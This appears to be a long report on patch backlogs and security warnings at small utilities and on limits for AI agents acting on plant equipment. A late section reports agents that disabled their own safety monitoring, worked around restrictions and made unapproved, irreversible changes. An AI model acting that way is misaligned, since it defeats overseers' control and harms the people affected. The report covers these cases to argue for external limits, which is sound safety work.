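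The security company Detectify studied 1,293 firms and found that between 86% and 97% of their open critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old (Zorz, 2026, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*). Flaws that are fixed quickly leave the list, so any list of open flaws fills up with old ones, and the figure doesn't mean that firms take more than 90 days to fix most flaws. It does suggest that a flaw still open after three months tends to stay open much longer.

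None of these results is specific to industrial controllers, medical devices or town governments. The data also include only organizations that have been scanned, by themselves or by someone else, and may miss a controller behind an unrecorded modem. The time a one-operator utility takes to fix flaws is therefore unknown. Fixes to its plant equipment probably take longer than the medians above, but its office computers, which can install updates automatically, may be fixed much sooner.

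In a survey of 1,300 security leaders, 59% of those at smaller companies named difficulty in testing patches as an obstacle (The IT Nerd, 2026, *66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched*). The share of companies that knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched was 66% among billion-dollar companies but only 27% among those with revenue below $250 million. Smaller companies may have fewer systems to patch, or may not know about the flaws they leave open. Even the smaller companies in the survey employ a security leader, which makes them very different from the example utility.

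Weak passwords and excessive permissions took a median of nearly eight months to resolve when they belonged to an outside supplier, according to Verizon data reported by Dataminr, even though misconfigurations like these should be quicker to fix. That delay matters to a utility whose installer set up the modem and knows its password.

### How long attackers take

Two recent measurements of how soon attackers exploit flaws seem to contradict each other. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports figures from the security company Rapid7 for 43 flaws. In the third quarter of 2026, attackers took an average of three days to start exploiting a newly disclosed serious flaw, and 71% of the exploitation began within a week. But Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, measured a median of 272 days between publication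 and confirmed exploitation for 1,656 flaws in CISA's catalog.

| Time from publication to confirmed exploitation | Share of catalog flaws |
|---|---|
| On the day of publication or before | 12.9% |
| 1 to 7 days | 10.6% |
| 8 to 30 days | 7.1% |
| 31 to 365 days | 22.6% |
| More than a year | 46.9% |

Rapid7 counted one quarter's newly exploited flaws, while the catalog has accumulated old and new ones over years. CISA may also confirm exploitation long after the first attack, which would make Heaton's gap too long. Rapid7's figures are the better guide to how fast attackers now start using a new flaw, but twenty-year-old equipment has plenty of old flaws, and Heaton's figures are the better guide to which flaws attackers keep using.

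The example utility needs 110 days to install a patch. By Heaton's figures, 31% to 53% of the flaws in the catalog would have been confirmed as exploited by then. The patch would often arrive too late to prevent the earliest attacks, but it would still be worth installing because so much exploitation comes later.

These percentages apply only to the small minority of flaws that attackers eventually use. According to Selden (2026), in *The patch tsunami is here, and it's not someone else's problem*, Google counted 10,477 newly disclosed flaws in July 2026, up from 5,045 in January, while attackers began exploiting an average of 18 a month between January and August. That average was 10.5 in 2025, so the danger is growing, but most new flaws do not require an emergency visit to the pump house.

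### Do more findings help?

Suppose the operator and contractor together can fix three findings a month. They start with eight validated findings, about as many as remained after validation in the invented scan, and the model reports *a* new ones each month. If *a* is at least three, the number still open after *m* months is

open findings = 8 + (a − 3)m

| New findings a month | Fixed in a year | Open after a year |
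|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 0 |
| 5 | 36 | 32 |
| 10 | 36 | 92 |

With two new findings a month, the team clears its backlog after eight months. At five a month, it is already working at full capacity, so doubling the number of findings gives it more to choose from but doesn't lead to more fixes.

A longer list of findings is useful if the model can identify the urgent ones. If an operator picks three findings at random from a list of ten, one of them urgent, it will fix 0.3 urgent findings on average. With a list of 40 that includes two urgent findings, the average falls to 0.15. With a perfect ranking, the operator would fix the one urgent finding on the first list and both on the second. A stronger scanner can therefore make a small utility safer or less safe, depending on how well someone sorts the results.

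The *half-life* model treats fixing more like radioactive decay. If an organization fixes half of its open findings every *h* days, the share still open after *t* days is

share still open = 0.5^(t/h)

Qualys found 35% of instances still open after 28 days, and about 9% of the instances had no near-term path to closure. If we set those 9% aside, the rest close with a half-life of 15.5 days. Applying a single half-life to all instances gives about 18.5 days, which is too optimistic because it would leave only 3% open after 90 days.

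| Assumption | 28 days | 90 days | 180 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life of 18.5 days | 35% | 3% | 0.1% | Almost none |
| 9% never fixed; half-life of 15.5 days for the rest | 35% | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| Half-life of 87 days, from Moody's median | 80% | 49% | 24% | 5% |
| Half-life of 180 days, invented for a small operator | 90% | 71% | 50% | 25% |

The half-life model works for office computers, where one automatic update can close hundreds of instances overnight. It fits the plant poorly because it assumes that people fix more when more findings are open. With 40 open findings and a half-life of 87 days, it predicts eight or nine fixes in the first month, but the example utility can manage only three. At that rate, fixing all 40 would take more than 13 months, even if no new ones arrived.

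Both models count findings, but one action by the operator can address several at once. Disconnecting one modem cuts off the internet route to every flaw in the controller behind it, known or unknown. If 12 of the 40 findings concern that controller, one trip to the pump house can reduce the danger from all 12. A tool that groups findings by the action that addresses them would therefore let the utility address more findings in the same number of hours.

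### The backlog upstream

Manufacturers and software maintainers have a backlog too. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its models. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by November 2, the ledger marked 217 findings as fixed, and maintainers had received another 4,866 that were not marked fixed. VulnCheck noted that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to its total since September but only 15 fixes, and called the result "a staggering failure".

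That judgment is too harsh, because the ledger lags behind the fixes. Anthropic reveals a finding's details only when its disclosure window closes, which gives maintainers time to act before attackers learn of the flaw. Anthropic's dashboard, which keeps a separate total, counted 629 patches among 5,087 reported findings on the same date. In September, Garrity noted that the dashboard stood at 421 and the ledger at 202. The dashboard total therefore rose by about 200 while the ledger added 15.

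The public count also leaves out repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products, because it covers only open-source projects (Cornelißen, 2026, in *Glasswing*).

Even by Anthropic's more favorable count, most of the reported findings have no patch. In May, the dashboard listed 1,596 reports and 97 patches, according to a message on Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists. Between then and November, maintainers received about 650 reports and produced about 100 patches each month, so the number of reports without a patch grew by about 550 a month, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of these reports are wrong, and others describe bugs that maintainers have no reason to fix, but maintainers still need time to assess them.

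Checking findings delays fixes at an even earlier stage. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November 2, but only 1,862 firm-reviewed findings had reached maintainers. Anthropic attributes much of the delay to limited capacity. In May it also said some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. *Security Stagflation*, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, describes the general pattern, in which reports multiply while the capacity to fix them stays flat.

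This backlog can affect a water plant through the software inside its equipment. Anthropic's published list includes a high-severity flaw in open62541, a free library that industrial devices use to communicate. When the library's maintainers release a fix, each manufacturer that uses the library has to build the fix into its own product. The example utility's 110-day process can't get past the first step until its equipment's manufacturer has done this. Anthropic acknowledges that a released patch may not be widely installed.

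A model company could help more by paying maintainers and manufacturers to fix flaws than by sending them more reports. Small operators should expect long periods when someone knows about a flaw but no patch exists.

### When the patch causes the outage

Even after a long wait for a patch, installing it immediately is risky because patching can itself take a network down. The US National Security Agency's classified internal network failed intermittently on November 17, 2026. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and other sources said the outage stemmed from the patching of flaws in PHP, a programming language common on websites (CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*).

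Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that the NSA staggered arrivals at its headquarters and had closed the campus to most employees by the evening. A source told Matishak that national security work continued unimpeded. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* that the agency's classified network appeared to be fixed by November 20.

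The accounts do not show that the NSA rushed the patch, and as of November 18 it was unknown whether AI had found the flaw. Still, an agency with some of the country's best technical staff needed about three days to recover. If a patch stopped the example utility's well pump, the town would have to rely on the water in its tower while its one operator, who may never have restored a controller, tried to get the pump running again.

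The choice between patching now and testing first can be put into numbers. Let *p* be the chance of an attack during the three-week compatibility test and *A* the damage from an attack. Let *q* be the chance that an untested patch breaks the pump and *D* the damage if it does. If the test reliably catches bad patches, the utility should install the patch immediately only if

pA > qD

Suppose an attack would cause 100 units of damage, a broken pump would cause 30, and one untested patch in ten breaks the pump. Patching immediately then has an expected loss of 3. If the modem stays open to the internet, the chance of an attack during testing might be 10%, which is an expected loss of 10, so the utility should patch immediately. If the contractor disconnects the modem, the chance might fall to 1%, which is an expected loss of 1, so the utility can test the patch first.

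The numbers are guesses, but across a wide range of values it is still better to cut off the attacker's route today and then patch carefully. For plant equipment, a model should by default recommend testing updates first, and it should never install one by itself. Automatic updates are still the better default for office laptops, because a failed update there does not interrupt the water supply.

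After the November outages, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said the government would ask companies to share more information about big patches before they take effect (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). Early notice would help a water utility book its contractor and fill its tower, but a list of older products the patch had already failed on would help more.

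### What to do until the fix arrives

Until then, the utility depends on *compensating controls*, such as isolating the system and strengthening sign-in. Tenable says a newly found flaw on an isolated, well-protected system is far less risky than an old one on an internet-facing system with weak sign-in. Tenable sells a product built on this idea, but the reasoning is sound, and it means a utility that cannot update its controller can still reduce its risk.

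Each control leaves some danger behind, which the model should describe along with the instructions.

| Control | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the modem | Strangers reaching the controller from the internet | Attacks from inside the plant's network; the operator has to drive to the well for readings |
| Put remote access behind a protected gateway | Connections from people without an account | A stolen contractor account, or a flaw in the gateway |
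| Turn the controller's key switch to "run" | Changes to the pump's program | The controller is still visible to anyone who could see it before |
| Separate the plant from the office network | An infected billing computer reaching the pumps | Laptops and memory sticks that people carry into the plant |
| Keep a backup and practice manual operation | A long outage | The attack itself |

This utility should disconnect the modem first, because doing so requires no patch and can be reversed. The operator will then need another way to know that the tower is filling, so before anyone unplugs the modem, the model should ask what information the modem carries and who will collect it instead.

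Secure settings also stop attacks that involve no software flaw. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that, in Verizon's data, 83% of the incidents in which intruders gained extra powers on a system did not involve exploiting a vulnerability. CIS publishes recommended settings, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and the figure concerns what intruders do after they get in. Software flaws are now the most common way in, starting 31% of breaches according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). A utility therefore needs both patches and secure settings.

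Controls also lapse over time. For example, an installer may plug the modem back in to diagnose a fault and forget to unplug it. The tool should mark a flaw behind a control as "contained" rather than "fixed" and schedule checks, perhaps monthly and after every contractor visit. A check can be as simple as trying to connect from outside the plant. If the control has failed, the tool should move the flaw back to the top of the list.

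### Which findings come first

Severity ratings are a weak basis for ranking flaws, since models tend to set them too high. Microsoft's *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small group of flaws, and it recommends ranking by the likelihood of exploitation, the system's exposure and the damage an intruder could do. Consistent with this, VulnCheck credited Anthropic with discovering 442 published flaws and found evidence that attackers had used two of them. Many of these flaws are recent, so the number exploited could rise.

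Known exploitation is a helpful signal because a lay user doesn't have to judge it. The tool can check every day whether a flaw is in CISA's catalog. But a flaw's absence from the catalog is weak evidence that nobody is exploiting it. Few researchers may be watching for attacks on an unusual controller, and most misconfigurations never get an entry. The organizations that did best in Qualys's data used other signs of likely attack to start fixing some flaws before CISA listed them.

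Exposure should therefore come first for the example utility. Of Rapid7's 43 newly exploited flaws, 34 required neither a sign-in nor any action by a user, so an attacker often needs nothing more than a route to the device. A reasonable order would be:

1. devices that anyone on the internet can reach and that could stop or contaminate the water;
2. other reachable devices with a flaw that attackers are known to use;
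3. known-exploited flaws on devices that only the office or plant network can reach;
4. everything else, ordered by what would happen if the device failed.

With this order, the open modem comes before a critical flaw in an isolated printer, even if no catalog mentions the modem. The order depends on an accurate device list, so finding unrecorded equipment should be one of the first tasks.

### Should the operator see only a few actions?

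The tool could show only as many actions as the operator can complete, for example three a month. Each would come with a time estimate and the name of the person who has to do it. When the operator finished one, the next would appear.

The arithmetic above is the main argument for this default. A utility that can fix three things gains nothing from reading a list of 40 unless the longer list leads it to better choices, and sorting the list takes time away from fixing. Organizations with far more staff also struggle with long lists. *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (Zorz, 2026) reports that, in a survey of 214 experts, nearly half of large enterprises shelved or closed unverified findings while their backlogs grew. The survey does not show that shorter lists produce more fixes, so the case for the limit rests on reasoning.

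One objection is that the tool would hide known dangers from the operator. If the fourth finding leads to a boil-water notice, the town will ask why the tool found the problem but did not show it to the operator. The ranking will sometimes be wrong. A town council that sees only three small tasks may also conclude that the plant needs no money.

The objection is serious because the limit can hide something the operator would have recognized further down the full list, for instance that a device the model ranks thirtieth controls the chlorine. An operator who works from the top would complete the same three actions with or without the limit.

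The risk that a short list will omit an important flaw justifies changing the tool's design more than removing the limit on how many findings it shows. Ranking findings by the operator's own answers about each device would prevent some of these omissions, and the tool can keep the complete list one click away. It should also send that list automatically to the contractor or an outside reviewer, so that at least one other person sees what the operator's screen leaves out. Flaws that only a new controller can remove belong on a separate page for the town council, with the cost of replacement and the control that reduces the risk in the meantime.

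The limit also needs an exception. If a device is reachable from the internet and its failure could interrupt or contaminate the water supply, the tool should show it immediately, even as a fourth or fifth item. If there are more such items than the operator can handle, the tool should tell the operator to call for outside help.

The screen at the example utility could then read: "You have three actions for December. Start with the modem at the Elm Street well, which takes about an hour and needs your contractor. The full list has another 29 findings, and your contractor has a copy. Two of those findings can't be fixed until the town replaces the controller." The operator gets a manageable amount of work and still knows that the plant has other weaknesses.

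## Whether small organizations act on security warnings

The closest evidence on whether small organizations would carry out a short list of security actions comes from experiments published between 2014 and 2021. Researchers found a flaw on thousands of other people's systems, warned some of the owners and tracked who fixed it. Warnings usually helped, but in several experiments most owners did not fix the flaw.

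### What the experiments found

In a typical experiment, researchers scan the internet for one flaw, look up a contact for each affected system, and choose at random which contacts to warn immediately and which to warn later. They then scan repeatedly to see how many systems in each group still have the flaw. The group warned later is needed for comparison because many flaws disappear without a warning, for instance when software updates itself.

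An early experiment tested warnings about Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read secrets from a server's memory. Three weeks after the flaw became public in April 2014, researchers emailed about half of 4,648 network contacts and waited nine days to email the rest. After eight days, 39.5% of the warned contacts had started fixing their servers, compared with 26.8% of the others. The researchers left out embedded devices, which are small computers built into other equipment, such as pump controllers, because many of their owners had no way to patch them. Those devices made up 56% of the vulnerable systems.

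A 2016 experiment tested warnings about equipment more like a water plant's. Researchers searched for industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach, including Siemens S7 devices, and wrote to the contacts registered for those networks. After two weeks, contacts who received a detailed email had acted about three times as often as the comparison group. But even with the most effective message, no more than 18% of contacts acted, and a contact counted as having acted if it secured just one of its devices.

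Other researchers sent warnings to website owners, who are often small businesses. Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016), in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, warned the owners of sites that ran outdated WordPress software or had flaws in their own scripts. Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2018), in *Didn’t You Hear Me?*, tried six kinds of email on more than 24,000 sites. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, wrote to 4,594 German website owners because a setting in Google Analytics, a visitor-counting tool, put them in breach of data protection law.

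| Experiment | Measured after | Warned owners who acted | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, 2014 | 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% |
| Exposed industrial controls, 2016 | 2 weeks | At most 18% | About a third of the rate for detailed emails |
| Outdated WordPress, 2016 | 1 month | 25–27% | 23% |
| Flaws in sites' own scripts, 2016 | 1 month | 9–17% | 2% |
| Exposed code archives, 2018 | 6 weeks | 20–26% | 13% |
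| Outdated WordPress, 2018 | 6 weeks | 16–18% | 14% |
| Infected home devices, 2019 | 2 weeks | 77% by email, 92% when cut off | 74% |
| Google Analytics setting, 2020 | 2 months | 57% | 9% |

The last two rows show why a fix rate needs to be compared with the rate among people who got no warning. When owners of infected home devices were warned by email, 77% of the devices recovered, but the rate was almost as high without a warning, partly because restarting a device removes the malware. The German warnings had a far larger effect despite a lower fix rate.

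### Reaching someone who can act

*Make notifications great again* lists the ways a warning can fail: the sender can't identify the right recipient, or the recipient distrusts, overlooks, ignores or misunderstands the message. Most of the early campaigns failed because their warnings didn't reach the recipients. In the 2016 website experiment, Stock and colleagues found that only 5.8% of their reports reached anyone. About 40% of the owners who read a report then fixed the flaw.

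At those rates, 100 reports lead to about two fixes. If better wording persuaded 60% of readers instead of 40%, the number of fixes would rise to between three and four. Getting the reports to half of the owners would raise it to 20. The estimate of 20 is probably too high, because owners who are easy to reach may also look after their sites better, but delivery still deserves attention before wording.

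Two years later, Stock and colleagues put an image in some of their emails that showed when someone opened the message. Recipients whose mail went through Google opened about 10% of the emails, compared with 45% for Microsoft, and the researchers blamed Google's spam filter. Addresses beginning with "security@" were the least useful, because 85% of the first emails to them bounced.

About a quarter of the owners of exposed code archives who opened the warning email read the detailed report, and about three-quarters of those readers fixed the problem. Only about a third of the WordPress owners who read the report fixed theirs. Stock and colleagues suggest that the WordPress owners had less technical knowledge and maintained their sites less. In both respects, they seem more like small operators than the archive owners do.

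Detailed emails sent directly to contacts prompted more action on warnings about industrial controls than warnings sent through official channels. After two days, 6.8% of the contacts emailed directly had acted, compared with 1.7% when the researchers went through national response teams and 1.0% when they asked US-CERT, which later became part of CISA, to pass on the warning. The US-CERT group did no better than contacts who received no warning, and the researchers suspected that the agency had not forwarded anything.

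For the example utility, a warning based on the modem's internet address would probably go to the cellular company, since the address belongs to its network. A model that the operator consults directly avoids most of these failures, so the fix rates among people who read the reports, roughly a third to three-quarters, are a better guide than the overall rates to what the operator might do. Even those rates may be too high, because they come from people who had only one flaw to fix.

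### Wording and sender

The German experiment gives the clearest evidence that a message's wording affects whether owners act on it. Maass and colleagues randomly varied the reason they gave for changing the setting. Before any reminder, 30% of owners acted on a message about visitors' privacy, 43% on one that cited the law, and 50% on one that also mentioned fines.

The sender mattered less. By the end, 60% of owners contacted by a university law group had acted, compared with 54% of those contacted by a computer science group. The rate for messages from a private citizen fell in between, even though owners rated those messages the least trustworthy. Maass and colleagues suggest that people consider whether the sender could make trouble for them. This could also explain why earlier experiments, which mainly varied how well known the sender was, found no clear difference.

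A small American utility would rarely face a comparable fine, and the German experiment excluded public bodies because the fines did not apply to them. A model can name a real consequence, such as a stopped pump or a boil-water notice, but it should not invent a legal threat to get a response. Nobody knows whether naming a real consequence would motivate a plant operator as strongly as a fine motivated website owners.

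Forceful wording is also riskier when the finding may be wrong. The program that checked the German websites never flagged a correctly configured site, whereas one in eight validated findings in the invented scan is false. Of the website owners who fixed the problem, 36% removed Google Analytics altogether instead of changing the setting. A water plant that reacted the same way could lose its tank readings, which it needs more than a website needs a visitor counter.

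The evidence for giving detailed instructions is fairly weak. In the 2016 industrial experiment, detailed emails were about 55% more effective than brief ones after two days, but the gap later narrowed and could have been due to chance. Stock and colleagues also tried a friendly first email that offered to send the details to the right person instead of including them. A larger share of recipients asked for the report than in any other group, but a smaller share fixed the flaw. The lower fix rate could also be due to chance, because this group was much smaller than the others.

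Instructions may have done little partly because the sender rarely knows which device is at fault. *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* explains that internet providers can usually give only generic cleanup advice because they don't know what kind of device is infected. A model with an accurate device list could name the controller, its location and the person who looks after it. That should make the instructions easier to follow, but none of these experiments tested it.

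### Letters, reminders and self-checks

In the German experiment, 60% of owners who received letters fixed the setting, compared with 49% of those who received emails. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) also found letters more effective in a second experiment. Letters may work better partly because they avoid spam filters. In the survey by Maass and colleagues, however, 85% of owners preferred to get future warnings by email, so asking operators how they want to receive findings may not identify the channel that works best. Postage for the whole experiment cost about €5,000, which would be a small expense for a state agency writing to a few thousand utilities.

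Reminders had mixed results in the experiments. In 2016, researchers sent a second warning to a random half of the contacts who had not acted after a month, and it made no difference. In the 2018 website experiment, the first reminder seemed to prompt more fixes but the second did not. In Germany, the share of owners who had acted rose from 41% before the reminder to 57% a month later, while the share in the comparison group rose from about 7% to 9%. One reminder is therefore reasonable, but if it fails, the tool should contact someone else instead of repeating the message.

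Maass and colleagues also gave owners a web page where they could test their own site, and 47% used it. Among sites that became compliant, half did so within about two hours of the first test. Owners typically ran two tests before they either got the setting right or gave up. These figures don't prove that the page caused more fixes, because every warned owner had access to it. An earlier experiment that withheld such a tool from some recipients found no significant difference. A self-check is still worth including in a product for small operators, because it can reveal a repair that didn't work.

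### Cutting off the connection

The most forceful approach is to restrict a customer's internet connection until the customer responds. In the experiment on infected home devices, a European internet provider redirected some customers to a page explaining the infection and blocked nearly all other sites. After two weeks, 92% of these customers' devices were clean, compared with 77% for customers warned by email and 74% for customers given no warning. Each group had only about 40 customers, but the difference between restricting the connection and giving no warning was statistically significant, while email had no measurable effect.

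Quarantine made the warning hard to miss. All 18 customers interviewed from the quarantined group remembered it, compared with only 8 of the 16 interviewed from the email group. Quarantine also gave customers a reason to act, although they could get back online without fixing anything. They could easily release themselves the first two times, according to Çetin, Altena and colleagues, who examined 1,736 quarantines at an internet provider. Providers can also quarantine customers before an infection. In *Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues studied this approach among 1,688 customers with vulnerable servers.

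Suddenly cutting off a water utility's connection could hide the tank's water level from the operator. The cellular company could instead block incoming connections from strangers and let the readings continue, after calling the utility to confirm that nothing else depends on those connections. This would also protect utilities that never read the warning. The companies that sell modem service to utilities could make this block the default for new customers.

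### CISA's warnings and free scanning

CISA has run the largest American programs of this kind. In its Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot, which began in 2023, the agency looked for internet-facing flaws that ransomware gangs exploit and warned the organizations that had them. It sent 1,754 warnings that year. After 852 of them (49%), the organization patched the device, protected it in another way or took it offline.

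That is a much better result than in most of the website experiments, and it comes from real organizations, including hospitals and local governments. But CISA had no comparison group, and some of the 852 would have acted anyway. In the experiments above, the share that acted without a warning ranged from 2% to 74%.

CISA also offers free scanning to water utilities and other infrastructure operators. A utility signs up, lists its internet addresses and receives a weekly report. By August 2024, 7,791 infrastructure organizations had enrolled. Even if all of them had been water or wastewater systems, they would have made up only about 5% of such systems in the country. CISA says organizations typically reduce their exposure by 40% within a year of joining. Those that volunteer are probably more willing to fix problems than those that don't, so the 40% figure can't be extended to the rest.

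The example utility should enroll, because the service is free and doesn't require it to judge a long list of uncertain findings. But CISA scans only the addresses the utility provides, so it would miss the unrecorded modem unless the utility first asked the cellular company for a list of every line billed to the town.

The July 2026 attacks are weak evidence about how an operator would respond to a finding that names the well and the modem. CISA and other agencies updated their public warning about attacks on exposed controllers five days before the Braham outage. The attacks that followed show that the warning did not get every exposed controller off the internet in time. They do not show that operators ignored it, because a utility that read the warning and disconnected its controller would not appear among the victims, and an operator could not disconnect a modem that nobody had recorded.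 Five days is also a short time, since even in the German experiment, where each owner received a personal message about a simple setting, most of the fixes took up to seven to ten days.

### How a model should deliver a finding

These results apply only partly to a dual-use model. Each experiment gave owners one or two problems, most of which they could fix at a keyboard. Among the German sites that complied, the fastest quarter did so within about three minutes of the first self-check. The example utility might have forty findings and need 110 days to patch one controller. Direct delivery and a clear consequence would probably help there too, but the size of the effect could be very different.

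The finding should go to the person who can act on it, which often isn't the person who reads it first. In the German survey, 31% of owners who had solved the problem said they had asked an outside service provider to do it. The tool should therefore produce a page that the plant operator can print or forward without rewriting. For the modem, it might read:

The work order for the Elm Street well assigns the job to the IT contractor, with the plant operator present. The problem is that people outside the plant can connect to the pump's controller. The first step is to agree on how the operator will read the tank level while the modem is off. The job is finished when a connection from outside fails, the pump starts and stops normally, and the operator can see the tank level.

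The last line adapts the self-check to a pump. If nobody marks the work as finished within two weeks, the tool should send one reminder. After that, it should alert a second person the utility has named in advance, such as the town manager.

Most owners who opened an email in the 2018 experiment never read the full report, so the message should include the first step instead of only a link.

The delivery method should make fake warnings easier to spot. Some German website owners offered the researchers their login details so that these strangers could fix the problem. An attacker could get the same offer by sending a convincing letter about a real flaw. At setup, the tool should tell the operator that it will never ask for a password in a message and that every genuine finding also appears in the utility's account. The operator can then check a suspicious warning by opening the account directly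 or calling the contractor on a number already posted in the plant.

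## Limits on what the model may do to live systems

Many security models now work as *agents*, meaning that they carry out steps themselves, such as scanning a network or editing a setting, instead of only giving advice. An agent connected to a well pump can stop the pump. A small operator therefore has to decide beforehand which steps the model may take on equipment in use.

### Six kinds of action

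The table runs roughly from the least dangerous kind of action to the most dangerous. The examples are invented.

| Action | What can go wrong in a water plant | What can go wrong in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents and saved configurations | The files are out of date, so the model misses the modem | The device list leaves out a ward's infusion pumps |
| Listening to network traffic | The contractor unplugs the wrong cable during setup | The recording contains patient records |
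| Probing devices | The controller freezes and the pump stops | A patient monitor restarts |
| Running an exploit as a test | The controller loses its program | A laboratory analyzer crashes with samples inside |
| Changing settings | A firewall rule cuts off the tank's level reading | Nurses can't open medication records |
| Installing patches | The pump's program doesn't run on the new version | An imaging machine stays out of service until the manufacturer repairs it |

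The first two send nothing to the equipment. The contractor listens by setting a network switch to copy its traffic to a separate computer, where the model can study it. This misses devices that rarely communicate, and it would also miss the well's modem, which uses the cellular network.

The order of the last three is debatable. An exploit deliberately makes a device act in unintended ways, but somebody is watching when it does, whereas a bad setting may go unnoticed until the tank runs low at night. The device matters as much as the action. Patching an office laptop is usually safer than probing a twenty-year-old controller, so useful permissions must specify both the device and the action.

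### Why a scan can stop an old controller

A scan sends a message to every address on a network, records which ones answer, and often sends more messages to identify the software. Office computers handle this routinely. An old controller may have one small processor that both runs the pump and answers network messages, and it may accept only a few connections at a time. Its makers may never have tested it with unexpected messages. A scan can crash the controller, or use up its connections and leave the operator's screen blank.

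Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, described three such accidents in *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (2005). In one, a robotic arm about nine feet long was on standby when a ping sweep, which only checks each address for a device, made it swing through half a circle. Another ping sweep froze a system in a chip factory and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. In the third, consultants testing a gas utility's office network strayed into the part connected to its control system, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

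These anecdotes don't show how often scans do damage. Newer equipment probably tolerates scans better, but the example utility's controller dates from about the same time as the report. The gas case is a warning even for plants with modern controllers, because the consultants meant to test only the office side.

NIST, the US standards body, advises care with scans in its guide to OT security and suggests listening to traffic or scanning a replica instead. In January 2026 it asked for public input on a new edition, according to Industrial Defender's *NIST Releases Pre-Draft Call for Updates to SP 800-82* (2026). Rules for scans by AI agents would be a useful addition. An ordinary scanner with fixed settings sends much the same messages each time, so a contractor can test it once on a spare device and then rely on it. An agent may act differently even when given the same instructions, so one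 harmless scan is weaker evidence that the next will be harmless.

### What governments advise

The main official guidance is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries wrote together. The guidance is voluntary.

The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. If the AI only makes recommendations, staff should put them through the plant's usual process for approving changes. If it changes the control logic directly, the agencies want points where a person can step in, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it.

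They want every process that uses AI to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual operation. The operator should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance has to be before the plant switches back, and emergency plans should explain how to bypass the AI. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill of running the equipment by hand, which is already scarce. In a SANS Institute survey reported by The IT Nerd (2026) in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, only 15% of respondents thought their organization could keep running fully by hand for more than 48 hours. Braham's tower usually holds about two days of water, so a town like it would most need manual operation after about 48 hours, when many organizations could no longer sustain it.

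The agencies prefer that the plant send data out to the AI rather than give the AI permanent access to the plant. They are less definite about *safety systems*, the separate equipment that shuts a process down when it becomes dangerous, such as a float switch that stops a pump before a tank overflows. They do not expressly forbid connecting AI to these systems, and go no further than warning that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A small operator needs a firmer rule that gives the model no route to safety equipment at all, because nobody on the staff could judge when an exception was justified.

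The principles only partly fit the example utility. They mostly concern AI that helps to run a plant, for example by predicting when a generator will fail, and a security model that probes devices raises different problems. They also call for commitment from the chief executive and the head of information security, and for involving a cybersecurity team and experts in OT, IT and AI. But the agencies also suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, including their own senses. That recommendation does suit a plant with a single operator, who can hear whether a pump is running even if they can't read a network log.

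Later guidance is stricter about agents. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies published in May for office IT, recommends agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The people who design or operate the system, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They should rate each action by its impact, likelihood and whether it can be reversed, and prevent an agent approved for low-risk work from moving on to riskier work by itself. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate gave similar advice about using agents for cyber defense. In October, NIST, CISA and the NSA listed ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that go wrong (Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

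The May guidance leaves each organization to work out which of its actions are low-risk, but a small operator lacks the expertise to judge this. A state agency or an industry association could rate the actions once for a common type of plant and share the ratings.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

Telling the model what it may not do is a weak way to enforce such ratings. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). The same month, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live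 internet access for all its internal evaluations. These cases show that agents can act this way, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

*ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (GovTech Review, 2026) describes a smaller case in Australia, where an AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate warned afterward that ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries make such behavior more likely.

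A plant operator's instructions will often be ambiguous. An agent told to "make sure nobody can get into the well's controller" might set a new password and lock out the operator, as the attackers did in July. The utility should therefore enforce limits on the agent outside the model. If the model has no password for the controller and no network route to it, the wording of the request matters much less.

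### What a lay operator's approval adds

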